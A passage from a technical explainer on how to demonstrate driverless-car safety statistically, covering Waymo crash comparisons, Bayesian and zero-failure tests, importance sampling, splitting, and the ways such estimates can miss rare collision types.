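Splitting the crashes by type has a similar effect. Waymo vehicles were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, about 30 percent fewer than the 13 expected for human drivers, but the exact interval for a count of 9 runs from 4 to 17, which includes 13.

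Waymo, which runs the fleet, calculated these numbers itself, but it used reports that federal rules require and publishes the underlying data. For the human benchmark, it leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that police never record. Without that last correction, Waymo would have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark instead of 82 percent fewer. Waymo also leaves a crash out of its serious-injury count if it could not obtain the police report in time, and because that count is 3, one or two more crashes would matter.

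An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the direction of the result. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. They read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

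That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a relative half-width of about 0.25. This half-width covers only chance variation, and deciding which crashes are reportable is a separate source of error. Teoh and colleagues classed only 22 percent of crashes involving highly automated vehicles as reportable or possibly reportable, so a slightly stricter or looser judgement would change the count noticeably.

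### Evidence from before the test

All these tests assume that nothing is known about the vehicle except its safety record. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, considers this unrealistic, because no developer puts a vehicle on the road without other reasons to trust it. In the same message, which Jones quotes, Strigini accepts RAND's main conclusion that driving without accidents is a slow way to prove safety if it is the only evidence.

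The alternative is Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability that the vehicle is safe and updates it as results come in. Critics can object that the starting probability is a guess. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) describes a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of the earlier evidence they can defend, considers every starting distribution consistent with it, and reports the least favourable result.

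For example, suppose earlier evidence makes an assessor 90 percent sure that p is at most a tenth of the limit, L, and the assessor knows nothing about the remaining 10 percent. The least favourable case puts the 90 percent exactly at a tenth of the limit and the other 10 percent just above the limit, where an unsafe vehicle has its best chance of a clean run. After n trials without a collision, the probability that the vehicle meets the limit is at least

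0.9e^(−0.1nL) / (0.9e^(−0.1nL) + 0.1e^(−nL))

The Bayesian probability that this vehicle meets the limit reaches 95 percent when nL is 0.83. For a limit of 1 in a million, that is 830,000 trials, compared with 3.0 million for the zero-failure test. The 95 percent in the zero-failure test has a different meaning, which is how often a vehicle at the limit would fail the test.

With weak earlier evidence, an assessor needs more trials than the ordinary test requires. One who starts out 50 percent sure needs 3.3 million trials, and one who starts out 10 percent sure needs 5.7 million. Any reduction in trials comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which the assessor has to defend.

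A short test adds almost nothing in either case. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. With the human death rate as the benchmark, that record would raise a starting confidence of 90 percent to only 90.1 percent. In 1993, Strigini and Littlewood similarly found that test flights before certification hardly strengthen a claim of one accident per billion hours for an airliner.

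Both methods usually assume that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions on real roads. The assumptions are easier to meet in simulation, because the tester can freeze the software version and draw every trial independently. Zhao and colleagues also note that some safety standards require non-Bayesian confidence, so a developer may not be free to choose between the methods.

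### Does any regulation set a number?

The European Union's current regulation for driverless vehicles sets no binding numerical limit. It requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an example, but manufacturers may use other measures. Manufacturers still set the criteria under the March 2026 amendment (European Commission, 2026).

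American drivers in 2013 caused about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, so the limit in the example is roughly three times stricter. A fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026.

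Simulation offers a way to avoid driving this distance. In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) divide driving into types of situation, such as a car cutting in or a car ahead braking. For each type, they multiply its hourly frequency in recorded traffic by the probability of a crash in simulation. They then combine the uncertainty of both numbers. Their abstract gives the example that this method can support a claim of less than 1 death per 10 million hours with 95 percent certainty.

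Their case study is a long way from supporting such a claim. They tested a simple cruise control system in three types of situation and estimated that, across all three, it would crash about once every five hours if the driver never intervened. They acknowledge that this rate is probably unacceptable, and say they chose a simple system partly to keep the demonstration clear.

The result also depended on just 63 hours of recorded driving by 20 people on one 50-kilometre route, which contained 297 cut-ins. For those cut-ins, the limited recordings contributed about 15 times as much uncertainty to the crash probability as the 10,000 simulations did. De Gelder and Op den Camp expect a much safer system to need far more recorded driving, because its few crashes would occur in situations that 63 hours of traffic rarely include.

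## How far can other sampling methods cut the number of trials?

When collisions are very rare, other sampling methods can replace tens of millions of trials with thousands. In published tests of automated vehicles, the saving ranges from a factor of about 2 to more than 100,000. These methods still estimate p from random trials, but they spend most of the computing time on dangerous situations and correct the estimate to account for this. Importance sampling changes the probabilities used to generate the traffic, while splitting keeps them and copies the trials that are heading towards a collision.

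### Importance sampling step by step

Let f(x) be the probability of an episode x under the naturalistic driving distribution. The tester replaces f with another distribution, f*, that makes dangerous episodes more common, and draws all the trials from f*. Counting the collisions in these trials would greatly overestimate p, so the tester multiplies each score by a weight:

weight L(x) = f(x) / f*(x)

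Suppose a certain cut-in happens once in 100,000 episodes of ordinary traffic and once in 100 episodes of the altered traffic. Its weight is 1/1,000, so a collision after this cut-in counts as a thousandth of a collision. The estimate is the sum of the weights of all trials that ended in a collision, divided by the number of trials:

estimated p = (1/n) × sum of L(x) over the trials with a collision

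This estimate is unbiased because f* cancels out. Under f*, an episode x occurs with probability f*(x) and contributes f(x)/f*(x) if it ends in a collision, so it contributes f(x) on average. Summing f(x) over all episodes that end in a collision gives p. The cancellation requires f* to give every possible collision some chance of occurring.

The precision depends on how much the weights vary. Let M be the average, under f*, of the squared weighted score, which is L² for a collision and zero otherwise. Zhao and colleagues derive the relative half-width and the number of trials in the same way as for crude Monte Carlo:

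relative half-width = z × √((M/p² − 1)/n)

n ≥ (z/β)² × (M/p² − 1)

If f* is the same as f, every weight is 1 and M equals p, which gives the crude formula with its factor of (1 − p)/p. Importance sampling saves trials by lowering M from p towards its minimum, p².

M reaches p² only if f* produces nothing but collisions, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Then f*(x) is f(x)/p for every collision, every weight is exactly p, and a single trial gives p exactly. Statisticians call this the zero-variance distribution. It can't be used in a real test because constructing it requires knowing p and which episodes end in a collision. It is still a useful target, since a good f* produces episodes like the rare ones in ordinary traffic that end in a collision.

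### A toy case

Suppose each trial has a danger score drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a collision occurs when the score exceeds 13.8. The probability of a collision is then e^−13.8, or about 1 in a million. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 43 million trials to estimate this probability with a relative half-width of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence.

Now the tester draws the scores from an exponential distribution with a mean of 13.8 instead. About 37 percent of the trials end in a collision, and the weight of a score x is

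L(x) = 13.8 × e^(−x + x/13.8)

A score just above 13.8 has a weight of 38 in a million. A score of 15 has a weight of 12.5 in a million, because the altered distribution produces it 80,000 times as often as the ordinary one, and a score of 20 has a weight of 0.12 in a million. For this distribution M/p² is 19.5, so the tester needs 42.7 × (19.5 − 1), or about 790 trials. About 290 of them end in a collision, with an average weight of 2.75 in a million. At 600 trials a second, the test takes just over a second instead of 20 hours.

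If collisions become rarer, the tester can raise the mean of the altered distribution to match the new collision threshold:

| Collision probability, p | Collision threshold | Crude Monte Carlo trials | Importance sampling trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 42,600 | 390 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 43 million | 790 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 43 billion | 1,190 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 43 trillion | 1,590 |

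Each time p falls by a factor of 1,000, crude Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as many trials, but importance sampling needs only about 400 more. The number of trials for importance sampling is roughly 58 times the natural logarithm of 1/p. According to Lam and Meesena, a well-designed method usually achieves this in problems where the probability falls exponentially, because it reduces the variance from the order of p to roughly the order of p², so the number of trials depends on p only through its logarithm.

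They also call importance sampling and similar methods "double-edged swords", because a poorly chosen f* can perform very badly. In the toy case, a tester who is too cautious and uses a mean of 2 needs 56,000 trials, because only one trial in a thousand ends in a collision and the weights vary widely. Overshooting does less harm here, since a mean of 100 needs 2,400 trials. The toy case is also unusually easy, because it has one random quantity and the tester knows exactly where collisions begin.

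### Lane changes

In their 2016 study of cut-ins, Zhao and colleagues altered the distributions of the distance between the cars and the time to collision. They took the reciprocals of both, so that dangerous values were large, and drew the reciprocals from exponential distributions with adjustable means.

They chose the means with the cross-entropy method, which improves f* in rounds. In each round, the computer simulates a batch of lane changes, picks out those that led to the event, and takes the weighted average of their values as the new mean. In the toy case, the average score among collisions is 14.8, so the method would settle on that mean, and the estimate would also need about 790 trials.

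For conflicts, the search shifted the distribution of distances and left the time to collision almost unchanged, because the definition of a conflict depends on distance. For crashes it did the reverse, because the simulated car's emergency brake reacts to the time to collision.

The altered distribution needed 364 lane changes to estimate the conflict probability to a relative half-width of 0.2 at 80 percent confidence, compared with 5,900 for crude Monte Carlo. That is a 16-fold reduction in trials. Zhao and colleagues report a factor of 2,770 for the same experiment because they compare miles driven. The 364 simulated lane changes covered 16.4 miles, about 72 metres each, while they count 7.64 miles per lane change for ordinary driving. Leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes accounts for the remaining factor of about 170. Crude Monte Carlo could leave it out too, because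 its trials can also start at the moment of the lane change.

The search for the means also takes trials. It used 100 lane changes per round, and the researchers took the values from the tenth round. With those 1,000 lane changes added to the 364, the method cuts the number of trials by a factor of only about 4.

For crashes, the paper reports that the number of miles falls by a factor of 11,700. If each crash trial also covered 72 metres, the 4,020 accelerated miles would be about 89,000 trials, compared with 6.2 million ordinary ones, a reduction by a factor of 70. The true factor is probably higher, because crash trials probably ran longer, since a simulation stops when the event occurs and crashes are harder to provoke.

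### Highway traffic

Episodes with many vehicles are harder to alter, because every manoeuvre of every vehicle adds a factor to the weight. In 2023, Feng and colleagues dealt with this by leaving almost all of the traffic unaltered. Every tenth of a second, a program calculates whether any surrounding vehicle could soon cause a crash. If none could, all vehicles draw their manoeuvres from the naturalistic distribution and the weight does not change. If at least one could, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes its most dangerous manoeuvre, while the others still draw from the naturalistic distribution.

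The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to increase a numerical reward. The reward is zero for an episode without a crash and negative for one with a crash, calculated from the weights so that its average equals −M. A higher average reward therefore means that the test needs fewer trials. The researchers discarded the uncritical moments from the training data, which on the two-lane highway were 99.78 percent of the time steps, because the useful examples would otherwise be lost among the uneventful ones.

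On the two-lane highway with 400-metre episodes, it took an average of 91,000 trials to reach a relative half-width of 0.3 in the altered traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. In the altered traffic, 3.2 episodes in 1,000 ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the ordinary rate, but the number of trials fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the weights were unequal. The 91,000 trials contain about 290 crashes, whereas crude Monte Carlo reaches the same precision with 30, so a weighted crash provides about a tenth as much information as an ordinary one.

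Feng and colleagues also compared 3.15 million altered episodes with their 234 million ordinary ones. The estimated crash rates agreed, both overall and by type of crash, but the ordinary run had only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a difference of 10 or 20 percent. Without further training, the same altered traffic also worked for a second simulated vehicle and cut the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. A developer who tests many versions of the software can therefore spread the training effort over all of them.

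The number of trials fell 1,500- to 2,300-fold for episodes of up to 4 kilometres, but only 940-fold for 25-kilometre trips. Only 4 percent of the 400-metre episodes on the two-lane road contained a critical moment, compared with 91 percent of the long trips, which ran on three lanes. Each critical moment multiplies the weight by another factor, so the weights of long trips vary more. On the three-lane road, the method needed 44,000 short episodes, totalling 17,600 kilometres, or 1,800 long trips, totalling 45,000 kilometres. Crude Monte Carlo needs about the same distance with short episodes as with long trips.

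### Test tracks

The largest reductions came when Feng and colleagues drove a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with 25 million and 21 million runs in ordinary traffic. If each highway run was one four-kilometre lap, the 156 runs covered 624 kilometres.

These savings, of 160,000 and 180,000, are the least certain in the paper. The researchers could not make the ordinary runs, so they calculated how many would be necessary from the same small experiment. The number of virtual crashes must also have been modest. If a share q of the trials ends in a collision, M/p² − 1 is at least 1/q − 1, its value when all the weights are equal. At 90 percent confidence, reaching a threshold of 0.3 in 156 runs therefore requires a crash in at least 16 percent of them, or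 about 25 crashes. With a few dozen crashes of unequal weight, the relative half-width is a rough estimate, and a test that stops when the half-width first drops below 0.3 may stop too early.

### A smaller gain in 500 dimensions

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method on a much larger problem. Their simulation describes each trial with about 500 random numbers, including the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds. Of these numbers, 404 are from the neural network that drives the surrounding cars, so the drivers differ slightly in each trial.

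At the start of the search, they could not rely on seeing the rare event itself, so in each round they took the most dangerous 1 percent of the trials, whatever their time to collision, and moved f* towards those. Over the rounds, the most dangerous 1 percent became more dangerous. The resulting traffic tended to box in the car under test, and the cars behind it drove 20 percent faster.

The paper reports 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as in ordinary simulation, but the number of trials needed does not fall by the same factor. For the rarest event, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, 100,000 altered trials gave a standard error of 45 percent of the estimate. The same number of ordinary trials gave 71 percent, so the altered trials cut the number needed by a factor of about 2.5. For the more common event, a time to collision below 0.20 seconds, ordinary trials were slightly more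 precise, with a standard error of 7.4 percent against 8.5 percent for altered trials. The search for f* also took 100 rounds of 5,000 trials, five times as many trials as the final test.

The researchers then tested a car that steers from camera images, which makes the simulation about 15 times slower. They cut the search to 20 rounds of 1,000 trials and still found up to 18 times as many dangerous events as in ordinary simulation.

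### Why the gains differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how rare the events are. Crude Monte Carlo needs fewer trials for common events, so other methods have fewer to save. The last column of the table gives the saving in the toy case at the same probability, for comparison and not as an upper limit.

| Experiment | Probability per trial | Ordinary trials | Accelerated trials | Saving | Saving in the toy case |
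|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, conflicts | 7 in 1,000 | 5,900 | 364 | 16 | 22 |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, under 0.14 seconds | 12 in a million | 250,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 5,400 |
| Feng and colleagues, roundabout | 3.4 in a million | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 | 18,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, highway track | 1.2 in a million | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 | 46,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, two-lane highway | 0.16 in a million | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 | 300,000 |

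The lane-change study is close to the toy case because its trials have just three random quantities and the danger rises steadily as the gap shrinks. It cut the number of trials by only a factor of 16 because conflicts are common, not because the method was poor.

The event O'Kelly and colleagues studied is almost as rare as the roundabout crashes, but their saving in trials is about a thousand times smaller, so rarity cannot explain their small gain. The number of altered quantities matters more here. Suppose a tester shifts 500 normally distributed quantities by a tenth of a standard deviation each, and none of them affects whether the car crashes. The shifts only add noise to the weights, but they multiply M by e^(500 × 0.1²), or about 148. With shifts of three tenths of a standard deviation, the factor is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹.

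O'Kelly and colleagues therefore kept f* close to ordinary traffic by letting the average of each of the 404 driver numbers move by at most 0.01. This made the weights manageable but also limited how dangerous the traffic could become. Even if an event with a probability of 12 in a million becomes ten times as common, it happens only about once in 8,000 trials.

Feng and colleagues had even more random quantities, since several vehicles choose a manoeuvre ten times a second, but they altered very few of them. Their method needs a reliable way to recognise the critical moments, which is possible when the program has the position and speed of every vehicle and can calculate what each manoeuvre would lead to. The method of O'Kelly and colleagues needs no such analysis, because it uses only the one number that the simulation returns per trial.

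Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, started from 44 real rear-end crashes and varied how long the driver looked away from the road and how hard the driver braked. Each crash had 1,005 combinations, few enough to simulate all of them with and without an automatic emergency brake, for a total of 88,440 simulations. The researchers could therefore compare each sampling method with the right answer, which is impossible in most studies.

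They added logical rules that exclude combinations whose outcome is already clear from earlier simulations. For example, if a driver who looks away for three seconds avoids the crash, one who looks away for two seconds and brakes equally hard should avoid it too. These rules reduced the error of one method by up to 90 percent. Since errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of trials, crude sampling would need about 100 times as many trials for the same improvement. Crashes were common in this study, occurring in 38.5 percent of the simulations without the emergency brake, so the results don't show how well the rules work for very rare events.

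### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues' Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling in laps of the simulated Mcity facility. As in the 2023 study, only one surrounding vehicle at a time departs from natural behaviour, but this test uses no trained network. A program estimates how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the vehicle under test. It then multiplies the probability of the dangerous manoeuvres by 3,000.

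The test caps the raised probability at 10 percent for collisions at intersections and 1 percent for those elsewhere. Suppose a driver at an intersection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of pulling out in front of the car, and the test raises this to 3 percent. If the driver pulls out, the test divides the episode's weight by 3,000. If not, it multiplies the weight by 0.99999/0.97, or about 1.03. On a straight road, the cap would limit the chance to 1 percent, so the test would divide the weight by only 1,000.

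The caps differ because simulated crashes are unevenly distributed. Most happen at intersections and fewer than 10 percent at roundabouts. Liu and colleagues found that the overall crash rate would take longer to converge if the caps were equal.

The rate of about three crashes per thousand miles for Autoware.Universe comes from about 3,500 of these laps. The researchers did not run an ordinary simulation of the same vehicle for comparison. Their claim that the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude rests on earlier experiments with safer vehicles.

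For a vehicle that crashes this often, the saving is probably small. Crude Monte Carlo needs 43 crashes, which would take only about 14,000 miles. If a lap is a mile long, the accelerated test covered up to 3,500 miles, a quarter of that distance. The saving would be much greater for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, for which crude Monte Carlo would need about 14 million miles.

### Splitting

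Splitting reaches a collision through a series of intermediate danger levels. The tester chooses levels such that a trial that has reached one of them has a fair chance of reaching the next. The collision probability is the product of these chances:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(collision, given the last level)

None of the factors is small, so each takes only a moderate number of trials to estimate.

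In the toy case, suppose the danger score builds up during the trial and the levels are 2.3, 4.6, 6.9, 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8. A trial has a 1 in 10 chance of passing from each level to the next, so its chance of passing all six is 1 in a million. The tester runs 2,300 trials and keeps the 230 or so that pass 2.3. The computer copies each of these about ten times, continues the copies from where they are with new random draws, and counts how many pass 4.6. It repeats this for each level up to 13.8.

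Each step contributes a relative variance of 9/2,300, and the six steps together give a relative half-width of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence. The total of about 13,800 trials is 17 times as many as importance sampling needs, but about 3,000 times fewer than crude Monte Carlo needs. For a probability of 1 in a billion, splitting needs nine steps of 3,500 trials each, or 31,000 trials in total. These figures assume that the copies behave like independent trials, but in practice copies of the same trial resemble each other, so a real test needs more trials.

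Splitting always draws traffic from its ordinary distribution, so the tester doesn't have to design an altered one or use weights. The tester does need a danger score that rises before a collision, such as one that increases as the cars get closer.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used a version that chooses the levels during the run. The computer ranks the trials by danger, discards a fixed share of them, starting with the safest, and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then makes small random changes to the copies, under a rule that keeps them distributed like ordinary traffic above the current danger level. For a given number of trials per level, the relative variance grows with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p.

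They applied this to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system for highways, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles with about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. They count any trial whose danger measure passes a chosen threshold as a failure, so the estimate is not necessarily a crash rate.

### A lane change where crude Monte Carlo found nothing

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, designed a case in which two automated cars move into the same gap in the middle lane, one from the left lane and one from the right. One of them can detect the other's intention once the two are close enough. After a short reaction time, it calculates the time to collision and decides whether to return to its original lane. Random disturbances act on both cars' positions.

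Their splitting method keeps the number of simulated trials the same at every level. If 300 out of 1,000 reach a level, the computer copies each three times and adds 100 more copies, chosen at random from the 300. If no trial reaches the next level, the estimate is zero, as with crude Monte Carlo, so the levels must not be too far apart.

Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) compare this method with crude Monte Carlo in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, an annual comparison of software for analysing random systems. They vary the size of the zone in which the cars can detect each other. A larger zone gives an earlier warning and makes a collision less likely.

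| Size of the detection zone (relative to the car) | Splitting | Crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6275 | 86 in a million | 79 in a million |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 in a million | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 in a million | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.54 in a million | 0 |

The lowest estimate is about 1 in 1.8 million. The zeros don't show whether the splitting estimates are correct, though Abate and colleagues take them as a sign that splitting is superior. Only the first row, where both methods produced collisions, provides a check, and there the two estimates differ by less than 10 percent.

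The crude estimate of exactly 79 in a million suggests a test of a million trials. If the crude test in the second row was the same length, it should have found seven or eight collisions at the splitting estimate of 7.6 in a million, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either that test was shorter or the splitting estimate is too high. A longer crude run would settle the question. If the probability is 7.6 in a million, 5.6 million trials would give a relative half-width of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence.

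### Finding failures without estimating their probability

Some methods produce many collisions but do not estimate p. They are useful for finding faults in the software, but their results are easy to mistake for crash rates.

In a July 2026 study, Warner and colleagues used two such methods to find collisions that ordinary trials of a commercial truck's planning software had missed. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose perception errors that lead to a collision, with a higher reward for more plausible errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a neural network to generate errors, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the network on those.

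After 1,000 training episodes each, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 trials, and the diffusion method caused one in nine of 300. The diffusion method was still more informative because the failures it found were more varied and more plausible. Stress testing kept finding variations of the same failure, and its errors were far less likely under the assumed sensor model. In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time. The other five were mistakes by the planner.

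A method of this kind could estimate p only if the tester could calculate how likely each trial was under both the altered and the ordinary distribution, since the trial's weight depends on both. Norden and colleagues show one way to obtain these likelihoods. After splitting has found a set of failures, they train a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that generates new examples and gives the exact probability density of each one. The tester can then weight the new failures and use them for importance sampling.

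The same tools can also serve different purposes. Before building their altered traffic, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test, with a reward of 20 for each crash and 0 otherwise. The network learned to surround the car and force it into a collision. This shows how the car can fail, but the reward did not favor likely crashes over unlikely ones. Only the later version, whose reward was based on the weights, was suitable for estimating the crash rate.

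Tests with fixed scenarios don't measure p either. Alongside the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues propose a Driver Licensing Test with 14 types of situation, from cut-ins to pedestrians crossing the road. They choose cases at several levels of difficulty, with more at the dangerous end, and run each one three times. Autoware.Universe failed 14 of the 46 cut-in cases. This 30 percent failure rate is not the vehicle's crash rate in cut-ins on the road, where easy cut-ins are much more common than in the test.

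## What errors does a small relative half-width leave unseen?

A small relative half-width means only that the estimate would change little if the tester repeated the same simulation with new random numbers. The estimate may be wrong because the traffic model or the simulator differs from the real world. With importance sampling, it may also be far too low because the altered traffic almost never produces some kinds of collision. The tester calculates the relative half-width from the collisions that did occur, so it can be small even when those kinds are missing.

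### Half the collisions missing

Suppose a random sideways push acts on a car, and its strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The car hits a barrier on the right if the push exceeds 4.75, and a truck on the left if it is below −4.75. Each collision has a probability of about 1 in a million, so p is about 2 in a million.

A tester who considers only the barrier draws the pushes from a bell curve centred on 4.75 and weights the results. The relative half-width falls to 0.3 at 95 percent confidence after about 230 trials. After a million trials, the relative half-width is below 0.005, but the estimate has settled at 1 in a million, half the true value.

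This altered distribution produces a collision with the truck about once in 10²¹ trials. Such a collision would have a weight of around 10¹⁵, so the estimate is still unbiased in theory, but no one will ever run enough trials to see one. If the tester knew the true variance, the formula would give a sample size of more than 10²² trials. Crude Monte Carlo needs 21 million, which would include about as many collisions with the truck as with the barrier.

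Arief and colleagues (2021) analyse this kind of example and prove that as collisions become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the relative error calculated from the run stays moderate and the estimate settles near the probability of the side the tester aimed at. The neglected side can be the more likely one. If the car hit the truck at −4.28 instead of −4.75, p would be about 10 in a million and the run would still give 1 in a million.

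Another test applied standard methods to an artificial problem with two random quantities and two separate collision regions, where the true probability could be calculated. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region, and its estimates were about 50 percent too low, although their calculated relative error was mostly below 5 percent. Splitting, which does not alter the distribution, gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low. The cross-entropy method with two bell curves did well, but choosing two requires knowing that there are two regions.

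### A network that learned to avoid crashes

Feng and colleagues found the same kind of underestimation in one version of their 2023 method. In that version, the neural network that sets the probability of dangerous manoeuvres learned from episodes it had generated itself. The crash rate in the altered traffic rose during training, which looked like progress, but the crash rate estimated from the finished traffic was lower than the estimate from ordinary simulation.

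They trace the problem to the reward. Only crashes lower it, so the network can raise its average reward by no longer producing the crashes with the largest weights. Once it stops using a manoeuvre that leads to a likely crash, no later episode can correct the mistake.

They solved this by collecting the training episodes in separate traffic that never changed. At each critical moment there, the most dangerous vehicle made its most dangerous manoeuvre with 1 percent probability. The estimates then agreed with the ordinary simulation.

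The corrected method still depends on a program that decides which moments are critical. The program errs on the side of flagging too many, which reduces the risk of missing a crash. But if a fifth of the vehicle's collisions happened at moments the program classifies as harmless, those collisions would occur at their ordinary rate of about 3 in 100 million episodes, and a test of 91,000 episodes would include one only about three times in a thousand. Estimates from the other tests would settle about 20 percent too low. This possibility should be taken seriously because, according to Liu and colleagues, driving software based on neural networks can fail during routine driving as well as in emergencies.

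### What 156 track runs can support

The test-track estimates of Feng and colleagues reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after 156 and 117 runs, with at least about two dozen crashes in each set. These samples are large enough for a rough estimate if the altered traffic produces every important type of crash fairly often. A type that occurs in 1 percent of the altered runs has a 21 percent chance of not appearing in 156 runs, and if its weight is large, it could account for much of p.

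The half-width also does not measure how closely the test resembled a road. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, so its sensors did not have to detect them. The researchers used a simplified traffic model because the full one would have needed around 10,000 laps even in the altered traffic.

On the urban track, the calculated figure of 21 million ordinary runs implies about 1.4 crashes per million runs. In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured about 3 crashes per thousand miles on a simulated route through the same facility, for a newer system from the same open-source project. The software, route and traffic model all differ, so both estimates may be correct for their own test. But a sampling error of 30 percent hardly matters compared with a gap on the order of a thousandfold. The track tests show that the method works with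 a real car, but they are weak evidence about how often that car would crash in real traffic.

### When a weighted estimate deserves trust

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, work out how many trials importance sampling needs without relying on the variance calculated from the run. They consider the collisions that ordinary traffic would produce and the weight that each would have in the altered run. Dividing each weight by p and averaging the logarithms of the results gives a number D, and the required number of trials is roughly e^D. In crude Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so this comes to 1/p. They call the variance calculated from the run an unreliable test of convergence, because a run can pass it at a sample size unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

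The rule assumes that the logarithms cluster around their average. In the example with the barrier and the truck, they are instead about 1 for barrier collisions and 48 for truck collisions, so the 40 billion trials calculated from their average are far too few.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption and gives an exact condition. As the number of trials grows and collisions become rarer, the estimate converges on p if and only if placing one collision, picked at random from ordinary traffic, in the altered run would change the estimate by a negligible share of p. A collision with the truck would dominate the estimate in any run shorter than about 10²¹ trials, so the condition fails.

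The same paper proves that a large number of collisions in the altered run is necessary but not sufficient, so a tester who sees hundreds of them can't conclude that the estimate is sound. Checking the exact condition requires a sample of ordinary collisions, which the tester lacks. A long crude run is a partial substitute, because the tester can calculate the weight that each of its collisions would have had in the altered traffic. Among 37 ordinary collisions, a type that makes up a tenth of all collisions would appear at least once with 98 percent probability.

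Beh and colleagues also prove that, in one idealised case, the best-fitting bell curve works without the number of trials having to grow as 1/p. In that case, the random quantities follow bell curves and a single flat boundary separates collisions from safe trials. They do not know whether the result holds for collision regions of other shapes, and even with a flat boundary the tester has to aim in almost exactly the right direction.

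That best-fitting curve is also so narrow that a few extreme collisions have enormous weights, and for p = 1 in a million their formulas give an infinite variance. A relative half-width calculated from such a run is a finite estimate of an infinite quantity. Beh and colleagues conjecture that crude Monte Carlo may converge faster once a run is long enough for both methods to work. A tester can avoid the infinite variance by keeping the altered curve as wide as the ordinary one, as in the barrier example.

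### The price of a guarantee

Testers can protect themselves by mixing ordinary trials into the altered ones. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share a of the trials from the altered distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − a), so a collision type that the altered distribution misses still turns up in the ordinary share. From this limit they derive an upper bound on p that holds for any number of trials n:

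estimated p + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted scores, calculated from the run, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is too low.

One test of the bound used a simulated drone with a failure probability of about 0.0137, measured with 100 million crude trials. The region where failures were expected left out some of the real ones, but the bound was still valid. With a million trials, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for a standard bound from crude Monte Carlo.

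The method loses its advantage when failures are very rare. With half the trials drawn from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 17/n. Showing that p is below 1 in a million would therefore take at least 17 million trials, whereas 3 million crude trials without a collision would be enough. The ordinary trials protect against unknown types of collision, and a tester needs about as many of them as in crude Monte Carlo.

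Arief and colleagues offer a guarantee that is easier to obtain but rests on a strong assumption. They assume that any situation more extreme in every respect than a collision is also a collision. Each safe trial then shows that every situation milder in all respects is also safe. The tester treats everything outside this proven safe area as a possible collision, and trains a neural network to simplify the area's outline without enlarging it. The tester then finds the most likely points in each part of the danger region and draws trials around all of them.

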